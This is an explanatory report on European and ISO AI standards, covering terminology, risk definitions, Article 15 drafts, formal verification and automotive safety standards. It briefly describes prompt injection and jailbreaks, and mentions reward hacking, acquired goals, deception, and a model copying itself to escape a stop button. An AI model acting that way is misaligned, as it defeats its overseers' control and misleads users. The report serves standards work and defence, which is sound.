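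The task group on inclusiveness also helps produce ETUC's free *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which covers AI projects in JTC 21, SC 42 and elsewhere. CEN-CENELEC counted about 500 subscribers. A researcher deciding whether to join can use it to find out which projects are active.

The October 2026 proposal for a new standardisation regulation could do more for academics. It would repeal the 2012 regulation that set up the Annex III system (Adach 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, it would strengthen the duty of European and national standards bodies to ensure that academia, civil society, small firms and public authorities can take part. It would also add transparency requirements and create repositories where people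 could read, for free, standards written under EU law. A duty to include academics would help most if it came with money for their time, because even with a free seat, the researcher in the example above would still work 700 hours unpaid.

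## What happens when a standard fixes the meaning of a safety term?

A researcher who joins a standards committee will find that it has already defined many of the words she uses. A definition imposes no requirement by itself, but it determines what every requirement containing the word covers. If a clause reads "autonomous systems shall have a human supervisor", a company has to check how the standard defines "autonomous" to see whether the clause applies to its product.

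### The vocabulary that AI standards share

SC 42's main definitions are in ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). SC 42 wrote it partly for use in other standards, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it as a European standard in 2023.

Under the ISO and IEC drafting rules, committees should keep to terminology that a basic standard has already fixed. A committee can do this by listing ISO/IEC 22989 as a normative reference, which makes its definitions part of the new standard. It can also copy an entry and note any changes. SC 42 copied the definition of "controllability" into its draft specification on that subject. ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI software, replaces "performance" with "functional correctness" in the definition of "robustness". The change was made because software engineers usually use "performance"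 to mean speed and efficiency, while AI researchers use it to mean how well a system does its task, as the software quality website arc42 explains.

Standards documents don't always define a term the same way. Jeon's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page for SC 42's group on trustworthiness, compares terms across 20 published and draft documents. "Bias" alone has three meanings: favouritism in a 2020 technical report, the distance between a model's prediction and a fair one in another, and a systematic difference in treatment in ISO/IEC 22989. Under the ISO/IEC 22989 definition, a tumour detector that deliberately applies a lower threshold to smokers is biased, even if nobody is worse off.

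### Four definitions beside research usage

| Term | ISO/IEC 22989 | Common use in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | An engineered system that generates outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | Any system built on a trained model, including one that has picked up goals nobody chose |
| Robustness | "ability of a system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances" | Performance under stated changes or attacks |
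| Reliability | "property of consistent intended behaviour and results" | How often a system fails over many runs |
| Trustworthiness | Ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way" | Whether people have good reason to rely on the system |

No system could maintain its performance under all circumstances, and no laboratory could test whether one did. A drafter who wants a verifiable robustness requirement still has to list the circumstances, as a research paper does. The definition also covers only whether performance stays level, so a classifier that is wrong 40% of the time in all conditions counts as perfectly robust.

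The online AI handbook entry *Robustness* also includes resistance to undesirable behaviour in reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. A system that learns to collect the reward without doing the task would fail under this definition, but it could pass under ISO's if the test measures performance by the reward.

The definition of "AI system" has a similar gap. An assessor who follows it will compare a system's outputs with the objectives people set, but the definition has no term for an objective the system acquired in training. The AI Act refers to "explicit or implicit objectives", which could cover acquired ones.

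A recruiter may expect a screening tool to be fast and an applicant may expect it to be fair, and the definition of trustworthiness doesn't rank these expectations. The useful part of the definition is "verifiable", because a developer's unsupported assurance can't meet that requirement.

The largest difference concerns autonomy. Under ISO/IEC 22989, an autonomous system can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside control. AI safety researchers usually call a system autonomous if it can work for a long time without help. A coding agent that spends ten hours on a task its user assigned is therefore autonomous in the researchers' sense but only "automated" under the standard, so the clause above about human supervisors would not cover it.

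### Terms without a definition

ISO/IEC 22989 doesn't define safety, alignment, deception or loss of control among its 35 general AI terms or its trustworthiness terms. The closest entry to loss of control is controllability, the property that lets a person or another external agent intervene in a system's functioning. A model with a stop button has that property, even if it could copy itself to another server before anyone pressed the button.

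SC 42 is updating the vocabulary for generative AI. The draft of Amendment 1 (ISO/IEC, *Information technology*, 2025) adds 17 entries, including "foundation model", "large language model", "prompt" and "token". Nearly all describe how the technology works, and none describes a way it can go wrong.

Alignment appears in the draft's explanatory text on societal impact. ISO/IEC describe it as the effort to ensure that the use and outcomes of AI systems "are aligned with the values and expectations of humans and human-centric objectives", and safety alignment as the part of that effort that puts safeguards into the system and its use.

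An alignment researcher would object that the draft's description covers outcomes and not what the model is trying to do. Suppose a model would give dangerous instructions, but a filter blocks every such answer. Under the draft's description, the filter counts as safety alignment. Many researchers would say the product is protected but the model is still misaligned, and they would want to know what happens when the filter fails. A standard that required "safety alignment" in this sense could therefore accept a filter as sufficient. However, the phrase isn't a numbered entry, so other committees can't import it in the usual way, and researchers still have time to propose something better.

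### How a definition gets in and how it changes

The common definition of trustworthiness came from an advisory group of JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, the group sorted an inventory by agreed criteria and issued two calls for contributions, which an eight-person task force reviewed. It then condensed the common elements into one sentence and asked other committees for contributions based on it. The sentence now appears, with small differences, in ISO/IEC 22989 and in ISO/IEC's technical specification *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022). The wording is probably so general because the group looked for common elements, so the definition has to suit a bank's servers as well as a chatbot.

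Changing a published entry requires an amendment, which goes through the same enquiry vote as a new standard. According to the standards catalogue Genorma, SC 42 registered Amendment 1 to the vocabulary on 27 October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. National members voted on the draft from 25 August to 17 November 2025, and the catalogue entry for the Slovenian edition forecast publication in March 2027. If that forecast holds, adding an entry for "large language model" will have taken about 41 months.

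A researcher who wants an entry on deception has missed the enquiry on that amendment. But according to *Information technology*, a project listing from the German standards body DIN, work on a second amendment began on 26 October 2025 in SC 42's working group on foundational standards. She could propose the entry through her national mirror committee. She should bring the definition, its source in the literature and a few cases that it includes or excludes, because drafters will test the wording on such cases.

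StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes a planned JTC 21 technical report that will give an overview of key terms and of how the AI Act standards fit together. The report will be purely informative, so a provider can't rely on its definitions for a presumption of conformity.

### Two meanings of risk

ISO/IEC 22989 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", a definition SC 42 took from ISO 31000, ISO's general standard on risk management. According to a note, the effect can be positive, negative or both, so risk includes opportunities. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, which excludes opportunities.

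Suppose a company screens 20,000 job applicants a year with software that saves it about €400,000. The software wrongly rejects 100 applicants because of a disability, and two of them sue and win €15,000 each. If the company's objectives are to fill posts cheaply and avoid legal costs, both the claims and the uncertain savings are effects on those objectives. It could weigh €30,000 against €400,000 and decide that the risk is worth taking. Under the Act's definition, the company has to start from the harm, which is a 0.5% chance that an applicant unfairly loses a job opportunity. Neither the savings nor the small number of lawsuits reduces that figure.

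Under the ISO definition, the company chooses its own objectives. If it makes fair treatment of applicants one of them, the 100 rejections count in full. The Act's definition prevents the company from offsetting the harm with its own gains, but somebody still has to decide whether 0.5% is acceptable.

ISO uses both definitions of risk. ISO/IEC Guide 51, its guide for writing safety standards, defines risk as the Act does, and standards for medical devices and machinery follow it. The definition based on objectives comes from standards for managing organisations. One of SC 42's technical reports, the 2020 overview of trustworthiness, accidentally combined the two. Jeon's matrix shows that the report took its definition of safety, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", from Guide 51 and its definition of risk from ISO 31000. Under the combined definitions, a badly missed sales target would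 count as a safety problem.

### Why the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001

This difference helped keep ISO/IEC 42001, which uses the management-standard idea of risk, out of the AI Act. Adopting the standard looked like an easy way to save time because, like the quality management system that Article 17 requires, it calls for documented policies, assigned responsibilities, monitoring and correction of problems.

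The European Commission assessed whether ISO/IEC 42001 could serve as the standard for Article 17 of the AI Act and found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and the overall purpose of the management system. The system in ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to help an organisation pursue its own objectives with AI, whereas the one in Article 17 is meant to ensure that the organisation's products comply with the Act. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 in its place.

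Changing the definition of "risk" would not have been enough, because the two purposes would still have differed. But every requirement in ISO/IEC 42001 to assess or treat risks depends on that definition. JTC 21 couldn't simply replace it and keep the rest of the standard, because a procedure for weighing risks against opportunities makes little sense if "risk" means only harm.

Defining risk to include opportunities as well as threats makes sense for a bank deciding where to use AI. The trouble came from reusing that definition in product safety law, where the people harmed are often not the ones who gain. A safety researcher can avoid this problem by reporting the likelihood and severity of a failure separately. A committee can use those results under either definition, whereas a single "risk score" that already includes the benefits is of little use for the AI Act.

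### Attacks on machine learning

Research vocabulary has become shared terminology more smoothly in computer security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks on AI systems and the defences against them. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to make a trained model err, for example by putting stickers on a road sign. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data. Privacy attacks extract information about the training data or the model. The taxonomy also covers attacks on generative AI, such as indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read.

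Researchers had used "evasion" and "poisoning" for about a decade before NIST published the first edition of its adversarial machine learning taxonomy, which kept both terms. Vassilev and colleagues describe their terminology as consistent with the research literature and intend it to inform other standards. This worked because researchers already agreed on what the terms described. Anyone can show an evasion attack by changing an image and watching the label change, so a definition only has to say which cases count. Researchers have no comparable demonstration that settles what deception is.

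The format also helped, because a NIST report needs no international ballot and NIST can update it as the field changes. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidance on adversarial machine learning threats* dates the two editions to January 2024 and March 2025, less than 15 months apart. Quick publication has drawbacks, and NIST had recorded an error for correction by June 2025. The report is also not binding, so its terms spread only if other drafters choose them.

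It is hard to say how much of the shared vocabulary comes from NIST. Article 15 of the AI Act also refers to data poisoning and model evasion, but the Commission's 2021 proposal already covered such attacks. Researchers had made the terms common enough for lawmakers and NIST to adopt them independently.

### Whether to define terms early

Agreeing on a definition early lets buyers compare results from different laboratories. One stated purpose of ISO/IEC 22989 is to help buyers compare products on properties such as robustness and safety. Laboratories that score jailbreaks by different rules can report different rates for the same model. Deception rates could differ in the same way if one laboratory counted every false claim a model makes about its own work and another counted only those that the model's log contradicts.

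Definitions also matter for legal certainty. A provider needs to know which events it must test for before it designs the tests. If the standard doesn't define a term precisely, authorities in the 27 EU countries may each interpret it differently, and the provider will learn which interpretation applies only in a dispute.

Fixing a term's meaning in a standard is risky because the committee may choose the wrong concept, and a correction may not reach every document that uses the term. A standard that cites ISO/IEC 22989 without a date adopts the latest edition, but one that cites a particular edition or copies the wording keeps the old meaning until its own committee revises it.

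ISO/IEC 22989 defines artificial general intelligence as an AI system that "addresses a broad range of tasks" with satisfactory performance. That may have seemed distant in 2022, but an ordinary chatbot now arguably meets the definition. A note to the entry gives a stronger sense, a system that can do every task a human can. A law that imposed duties on artificial general intelligence would cover thousands of products under the main definition but might cover none under the note's.

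Committees can correct such mistakes when they try out a definition in a non-binding document. SC 42 defined bias as "favouritism" in a 2020 technical report, then replaced that definition in the full standard two years later. Jeon's matrix lists most of the report's definitions as early wording that SC 42 has since dropped. Few companies have probably built procedures around them, because a technical report contains no requirements.

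It is better to fix a term early when researchers agree on the phenomenon and differ only on the label, as they did with poisoning. For alignment and deception, where researchers dispute the concept, a committee would do better to define the quantity that a particular test measures. "Share of answers that contradict the system's own log" is a clumsy phrase, but two laboratories can count it the same way, and the committee doesn't have to decide whether a model can intend to deceive. The phrase can stay in use if researchers later change their minds about deception. Such a test may or may not be mature enough for a standard.

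## What research was missing when Europe drafted standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity?

Researchers have studied accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for much longer than deception or alignment, and they agree far more on what the terms mean. The AI Act also makes all three a legal duty, so European drafters had to write requirements for them even though the research behind several of those requirements wasn't ready.

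### What Article 15 demands

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. For robustness, a system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings. If it keeps learning after sale, the provider must also limit the risk that its biased outputs distort its later learning. For cybersecurity, it must resist outsiders' attempts to change its use, outputs or performance. The Article lists five threats: data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), inputs designed to fool the model, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

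Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for accidents and attacks alike, but the EU AI Act separates them. Dirt on a camera lens that makes a system misread an image is a robustness problem, while a pattern someone sticks on the lens to cause the same mistake is a cybersecurity problem. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, set out to connect the legal terms with those of machine-learning research. Researchers need this connection because one experiment on image errors may be relevant to two draft standards written by different working groups.

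Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Legislators evidently knew that many of these methods didn't exist yet.

### Where the drafts stand

| Duty | Draft | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Project begun in August 2026 |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Project begun in August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Sent to public enquiry in May 2026; publication forecast for January 2027 |

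Accuracy and robustness used to share one draft, prEN 18229-2. In February 2026, ETUC reported that the working group had finished its version and was about to send it to the Commission, ahead of the public enquiry. By July, Part 2 covered transparency and Part 3 covered human oversight, with no part for accuracy or robustness, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. Accuracy and robustness then became separate drafts, as they are separate subjects in the Commission's request. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry for accuracy gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the project, and DIN gives the same date for robustness. The Commission's review may have prompted the split, but that is a guess from the order of events.

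The old number, prEN 18229-2, still causes confusion. DIN's entry for Part 2 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* is titled "Accuracy and robustness" but describes the transparency draft. AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, has published a non-binding robustness guide for providers to use until the harmonised standards arrive. The guide also refers to prEN 18229-2, so a provider who orders that draft today may get one about transparency.

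The new projects began less than seven months before the Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027. They can reuse the earlier text, but approval may take more than one attempt. According to ETUC, the quality management draft, EN 18286, did not get the required approval at its enquiry and drew 1,288 comments. The October 2025 shortcut allows a draft to skip the formal vote only after a positive enquiry, so EN 18286 may have gone through a formal vote.

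The cybersecurity draft went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date listed in the iTeh Standards catalogue. Providers can't yet claim a presumption of conformity for Article 15, because EN 18286 covers only Article 17.

Adam Leon Smith's newsletter post *What happened* attributes the delays partly to the regulator wanting standards in areas with no existing state of the art. Experts are also in short supply, and StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* is an open call for specialists in robustness or accuracy to join JTC 21 and help write the text.

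### Metrics that differ by task

Suppose 1,000 people have a scan and 20 have a tumour. A program that labels every scan healthy is right 98% of the time but finds no tumours. A second program finds 18 of the 20 but raises 49 false alarms, so it is right only 94.9% of the time. Almost any doctor would prefer the second program, so plain accuracy is the wrong metric here. For a system that summarises documents, nobody can count right answers this way, because many different summaries are acceptable.

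Researchers have good metrics for single tasks but none that works across all of them. Standards bodies are turning the single-task metrics into standards. In July 2026 Portail Qualité listed three as still in development: ISO/IEC 4213 for tasks such as classification and recommendation, ISO/IEC 23282 for language systems, and prEN 18281 for computer vision.

Robustness is harder still, because its meaning varies even within one task. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) defines it by which aspect of performance should stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand, and the environment in which it operates. The use case, the data and the model all affect which disturbances matter. A hospital might need its tumour detector to keep finding tumours when it buys a new scanner, while a border agency might need face matching to keep working in poor light. The Commission's request calls for a range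 of technical options so that providers can choose what suits the system's purpose. *Lost in Vagueness* argues that the planned standards lack that detail, and proposes layered standards that take account of context.

According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, the accuracy draft is for providers in any sector, so it has to give rules for choosing metrics, as the JRC brief expected. The JRC also wants the standard to set the technical conditions under which providers measure and report robustness. When the subjects shared a draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry listed general requirements and "a method to contextualize those" for particular domains or applications. The scope of the accuracy part no longer mentions the method, which is a bad sign. A short scope can omit things that the text contains, but if the method has been dropped, providers have lost the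 part that would have helped them most.

A study testing the rule for choosing between metrics would be more useful than another metric, which would not fill this gap. Five teams could independently apply the draft's criteria to the same ten systems, including several competing tumour detectors. If the teams choose metrics that rank the detectors differently, the rule allows the arbitrary choices that the Commission's checklist is meant to exclude. The study would need no new algorithm and could finish within a year.

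### Pass marks without a basis

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level without giving a number. The cybersecurity draft has a clause on acceptance criteria, but its contents list shows that clause on page 39 with four other headings, so it can't be much longer than a paragraph and has little room for limits on five kinds of attack. Another clause links accepting cybersecurity risks to the provider's wider risk management. Under prEN 18228, the provider sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so in practice it chooses a limit and writes down its reasons.

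That may be the best a committee can do at present, since the right limit differs by use. Researchers could still give providers and assessors something to compare a limit with. For most high-risk uses, people already do the job the system would take over, yet few studies measure how often they make mistakes under working conditions. A study could give 50 recruiters the same 200 applications, use a panel's careful assessment as the reference, and report the recruiters' error rates for different groups of applicants. A provider that accepted a higher error rate than the recruiters' would then have to explain why.

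A human baseline would make a poor pass mark by itself. It could carry an unfair practice into the standard, and different people also make different errors. If 100 employers use 100 recruiters, an applicant whom one recruiter misjudges still has 99 chances. If all 100 buy the same software, an applicant it misjudges may fail everywhere. The study would therefore have to report both the number of errors and how often they affect the same people.

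### Attacks nobody has tried yet

The cybersecurity draft follows the law closely. For each of the five threats in Article 15, it has five clauses, on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the attack. Under its testing clauses, the provider identifies the relevant attacks, designs and runs the tests, and considers how much the attacker knows. The draft has no normative references, so it doesn't make any outside test method binding.

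Two of the draft's principles show that the drafters had limited trust in the available techniques. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure and justify the choice in its technical documentation. The draft also rightly offers no guarantee against all possible attacks, because a system can pass a test against known attacks and still fail against a new one.

Some of the definitions would exclude important attacks if an assessor read them strictly. The draft defines an "adversarial example" as having a "small perturbation" compared with a normal input. That fits altered images, but a jailbreak can be a two-page story that looks nothing like an ordinary question. The draft defines prompt injection separately and has a clause on threats to generative AI, but judging by the page numbers, that clause is about a page long at most. Data poisoning, a much older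 research subject, gets about two pages.

Work at ISO/IEC and ETSI, the European standards organisation for telecommunications, also helps to name the attacks. ISO/IEC 27090, from the ISO/IEC subcommittee for information security rather than SC 42, will give guidance on security threats to AI systems. JTC 21 took its definitions of data poisoning and model theft from a draft of that standard, with small changes. ETSI's committee on securing AI was drafting a report on mitigation strategies in 2024, according to a Portail Qualité list, and ETSI published a specification of baseline security requirements for AI systems in 2025. But none of these documents gives a provider a presumption of conformity, and lists of threats and defences don't measure how strong a defence is.

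Research on attack effort could supply such a measure. Security evaluators already rate attacks on products such as smart cards by the time, expertise, equipment and inside knowledge they require. For AI systems, researchers could give several independent teams the same system and 40 hours each, and record how each team's success rate grows over that time. If the teams' curves are similar, a standard could require that a system withstand a stated amount of skilled effort, and testers could keep inventing new attacks without making the clause obsolete. If the curves differ widely, the committee will know that red-team results depend mostly on which team the provider hires.

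### What formal verification can prove

Within limits, formal verification avoids the problem of untried attacks by proving a mathematical statement about every input in a defined range. SC 42 included it in the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. The series began with ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) -- Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), an overview published as a technical report. Part 2, an international standard from 2023, covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties.

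A very small network shows what such a proof involves. Its inputs are the brightness of two pixels, *a* and *b*, on a scale from 0 to 1. It calculates 2*a* − *b* and *a* + *b*, replaces any negative value with zero, and subtracts the second value from the first. A positive result means "tumour". For an image with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.2, the two values are 1.0 and 0.8, so the result is 0.2 and the network reports a tumour.

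Suppose noise can change each pixel by up to 0.05. No tester can try every possible change, but a verification tool can calculate with whole ranges:

1. Pixel *a* lies between 0.55 and 0.65, and pixel *b* between 0.15 and 0.25.
2. The first value is therefore at least 2 × 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.85, and the second is at most 0.65 + 0.25 = 0.90.
3. The result is at least 0.85 − 0.90 = −0.05, so this calculation can't rule out a missed tumour.

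The bound is too pessimistic because it uses *a* = 0.55 for the first value and *a* = 0.65 for the second, and one pixel can't have both brightnesses. A more exact method uses the same *a* for both values. Both values stay positive over the whole range, so the rule about negative values never applies and the network reduces to (2*a* − *b*) − (*a* + *b*) = *a* − 2*b*. The smallest possible result is 0.55 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.05, which is positive. This proves that no change of up to 0.05 per pixel hides the tumour, including changes that nobody has thought of.

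If the noise can reach 0.07, the smallest result is 0.53 − 2 × 0.27 = −0.01, so the proof fails. The tool can then show the image that the network gets wrong.

Random testing would probably miss the failure on that image. Only about 1 in 780 changes of up to 0.07 flips the answer, so a tester who tried 300 at random would see no failure 68% of the time. An attacker searching for the worst case would find a failure quickly. Part 3 of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, covers statistical methods, which explore a wide range of inputs and can reinforce any other assessment. National members had until 27 April 2026 to vote on its draft.

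Formal verification suited standardisation because the property it checks has an exact definition, so two laboratories with the same network and range can't correctly reach opposite verdicts. Someone still has to decide whether 0.05 is the right amount of noise, and running the proof requires the network's internal parameters, which a buyer seldom has.

The method doesn't scale to large language models, for several reasons:

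- In the example, the rule about negative values never applied. In larger networks it may or may not apply at thousands of points, and each undecided point can double the number of cases to check. With 30 there are about a billion. Verification tools avoid checking most of them, but no known method avoids this growth in the worst case.
- The cheaper calculation with ranges becomes useless in deep networks. The example's range grew from 0.1 wide at the input to 0.5 at the output. If it grew fivefold every two layers, it would be nearly 10 million times wider after 20.
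- Language models also multiply quantities that all depend on the input, which makes tight bounds harder to calculate.
- Text has no natural equivalent of a small change in brightness. Adding "not" to a sentence is a tiny edit that reverses its meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. Even if a tester allows only five word swaps in a 50-word prompt, with ten substitutes for each word, there are about 210 billion prompts to cover.
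- The tool needs a formula for failure. "The result is negative" is one, but nobody has a formula for "the answer helps someone build a weapon".

Researchers can verify some small language classifiers against word swaps, and a committee could use such proofs for a narrow component, but an assessor would learn very little from them about a chatbot. Even for small networks, the standard hasn't become part of the European set. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* entry for the project to adopt Part 2 unchanged shows its last step in January 2023, and Portail Qualité's July 2026 list of JTC 21's main projects doesn't include it.

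### Combining results for components

Article 15 applies to the whole system, but researchers mostly test models. The JRC expects the standards to cover high-risk systems that use a general-purpose model as a component. The company selling such a system often has only the model supplier's test results.

Suppose a welfare office uses a language model to help assess claims, and a filter checks each document first. Some claimants hide instructions to the model in their letters. Tests show that the model obeys 2% of these instructions and the filter misses 5%. If these failures are independent, 0.1% of the attacks succeed. If the filter misses every instruction that the model would obey, 2% succeed. The system's failure rate can therefore differ by a factor of 20 even when both component tests are correct.

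Assuming that a model and its filter fail independently is a poor default, because the filter is often a language model too and may have learned from similar data. There is no accepted method for calculating their combined failure rate from the separate rates. The cybersecurity draft has clauses on composite and red-team testing and on "life cycle triggers", presumably the points at which a provider has to test. Testing the assembled system is the right approach in principle, but it becomes expensive if the supplier updates the model every few weeks and each update requires another round of tests.

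A study could take 20 systems built from common models and filters, attack each component alone, and then attack the assembled system with the same inputs to measure how often the components fail together. If that rate is similar across many systems, a standard could give a cautious rule for combining component results, and providers could test the full system only after major changes. If it varies unpredictably, the committee would have good evidence for requiring a full test every time.

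### From the benchmark to the field

A provider can calculate part of the difference between test results and field performance before selling a system. Take a program that detects 90% of tumours and correctly clears 95% of healthy people. In a test set where half the scans show a tumour, about 95% of its alarms are right. In a screening programme where 1 person in 100 has a tumour, only about 15% of its alarms are right. The provider can work out this drop if it knows how common the disease is, but it can't calculate the effect of a different scanner, or of staff who stop checking the program's answers after a month without problems.

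The logging draft, prEN 18229-1, covers some of this after a system is sold. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* sample shows that a system's log can record changes in the accuracy of its predictions, and a clause covers events for monitoring after the system is on the market. If an identified hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider has to keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. These logs would be valuable to researchers, but the draft gives researchers no right to see them.

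Logs can be used to measure a system's accuracy only if the correct answer eventually becomes known. When a system rejects a job applicant, the employer never learns how that person would have done. The employer could find that 95% of the people it hired did well and still not know how many qualified applicants the system rejected.

To fill this gap, researchers would need to study systems in use. They would record the error rate that the benchmark predicts, then have independent assessors judge a random sample of real cases, including rejections. About 460 cases are enough to measure an error rate of around 5% to within 2 percentage points. The sample is modest, but the cases are hard to access because the provider and its customer must both agree to let outsiders look for mistakes. If researchers did this for a few dozen systems, a committee could see which benchmarks predict field performance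 and which kinds of system need a larger safety margin.

### Feedback loops after deployment

Some systems create the data they later learn from. Suppose a benefits agency carries out 1,000 inspections a year across two districts, and 5% of claims in each are fraudulent. Out of habit, it starts with 600 inspections in the first district and 400 in the second, and finds 30 and 20 cases. A system that learns to assign inspections to the district where inspectors found the most cases will assign all 1,000 to the first the following year. Inspectors will then find 50 cases there and none in the second, which seems to confirm the system's choice.

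Researchers understand feedback loops this simple. If the system compared cases per inspection, it would find a rate of 5% in both districts. It could also keep some inspections random, so that it continues to collect data on places it would otherwise not select. Loops are harder to detect when they run through people, for instance when teachers expect less of pupils whom a system has marked as weak, and those pupils' later grades are used to train the next version.

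Article 15 covers feedback loops only for systems that continue to learn after sale. A provider that sells a fixed system and trains the next version on records from the field can create the same loops more slowly, and the wording may not cover that case.

The published parts of the European drafts do little about feedback loops. The cybersecurity draft covers training data manipulated by an attacker, but a loop can arise without one. The logging draft has a clause on reassessing which events to log, which could help a provider notice a loop but not prevent one. Loops fit best in the new robustness part, but they also concern the drafts on bias and datasets, which a different working group is writing. A provider could follow all three and find that none deals with loops because each leaves them to another draft.

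A useful experiment would retrain two versions of a system several times. One version would learn only from the cases it selected, and the other would also learn from a small random share of cases, perhaps 5%. Researchers would then compare how far each drifts from an independent measure of the truth. Simulations can narrow down which share to try, but a committee will want evidence from at least one real service. If the service retrains once a year, four rounds take four years, which is longer than the average European standard takes to draft.

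## What does the car industry's experience with machine learning show?

In the 2010s, several years before the European drafts, carmakers ran into similar gaps when they put neural networks into driver assistance under a safety standard written for ordinary software. Researchers described the mismatch in 2017, and in December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles. Safety researchers therefore have a fairly complete case to learn from.

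### Why ISO 26262 fits a neural network badly

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers functional safety, which concerns the risk that a car's electrical or electronic systems hurt someone by malfunctioning. Engineers list the hazards, such as sudden braking on a motorway, and give each an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A (lowest risk) to D (highest). Every requirement for controlling a hazard inherits its rating, which determines how rigorous the work has to be. For example, ISO 26262 highly recommends independent parallel redundancy at ASIL D but makes no recommendation about it at ASIL A.

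The method assumes that someone has fully specified what each component should do, so that engineers can check each stage against the one before. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, explained why a trained network breaks this assumption. An engineer can write down when an airbag should fire, but nobody can write complete rules for recognising a pedestrian. Developers instead train the network on thousands of example pictures, which cannot cover every case.

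ISO 26262 also defines a hazard as something caused by malfunctioning behaviour. A network that misses one pedestrian in a thousand may have no hardware fault or coding error and may be working as well as its developers could make it. Salay and colleagues thought engineers could still treat a poor training set as a fault and a missed pedestrian as a failure. They worried more about harm that occurs without a malfunction, such as when a driver stops watching the road because the steering assistance usually works.

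They then reviewed the 75 software techniques in Part 6 of the standard. Of these, 34 concern single units of code, and about 40% of those 34 did not apply to a learned component. One, for example, forbids using a variable name for several purposes, and a neural network has no variable names. Most of the highly recommended techniques that did carry over belonged to the lower ASIL ratings, so the standard was least useful for the highest-risk functions. The 40% figure is based on three people's judgement, and another team might have decided that some of those techniques could be adapted.

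Salay and colleagues recommended that standards state the intent of each technique, for example by asking for any accepted way of making a component easier to understand. They also suggested partial specifications. For example, nobody can define a pedestrian completely, but a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, so a program can discard taller detections. They advised against having one network control the car from camera to steering wheel, because an assessor would have no separate parts to examine.

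### Harm without a fault: SOTIF

ISO 21448 deals with "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise because the specification has gaps or the system performs too poorly, even though nothing is broken. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) was a 54-page publicly available specification (PAS). The full standard that replaced it in June 2022 has 181 pages. The standard covers misuse that a carmaker could reasonably foresee, but excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse.

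SOTIF sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. A pedestrian detector might give these examples:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: someone crosses in daylight and the car stops in time | Area 2: someone in a dark coat crosses at dusk and the detector reacts late |
| Unknown | Area 4: someone crosses under a striped umbrella, which nobody tested, and the car stops in time | Area 3: someone crosses at dusk carrying a large mirror, which nobody tested, and the detector misses them |

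Developers try to shrink Areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. In the example of the dark coat at dusk, suppose the car travels at 50 km/h, needs half a second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It covers about 7 metres while reacting and 14 while braking, so it has to detect the pedestrian at least 21 metres away. The detector's range is 40 metres in daylight, but track tests with a dummy in a dark coat show that it is only 15 metres at dusk, so the car would hit the dummy at about 32 km/h.

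Every part is working to its specification, so a search for faults finds nothing to repair. Under SOTIF, dusk and dark clothing together form a triggering condition, and the developer has to change the function because the risk is too high. One option is to limit the car to 40 km/h in low light, so that it can stop in just over 14 metres, within the detector's range. If repeated track tests confirm this, the scenario moves to Area 1.

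Developers can't handle the mirror this way until somebody thinks of it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a process in which developers validate the system by searching for unknown hazardous scenarios. They add any they find to the known ones and repeat the analysis. They also estimate how likely drivers are to meet one they haven't found. If test cars drive a million kilometres at dusk without a new hazardous event, the developers can say with 95% confidence that such events occur fewer than about three times per million kilometres. That holds only if the test roads resemble the ones customers use.

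### Safety cases, and the AMLAS method from York

A developer that finishes the SOTIF process still has to persuade someone else that the remaining risk is acceptable. UL 4600, a 2020 standard from the US standards organisation UL for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, requires the developer to make that argument in a safety case. It lists topics the safety case has to cover and lets the developer choose most of the tests.

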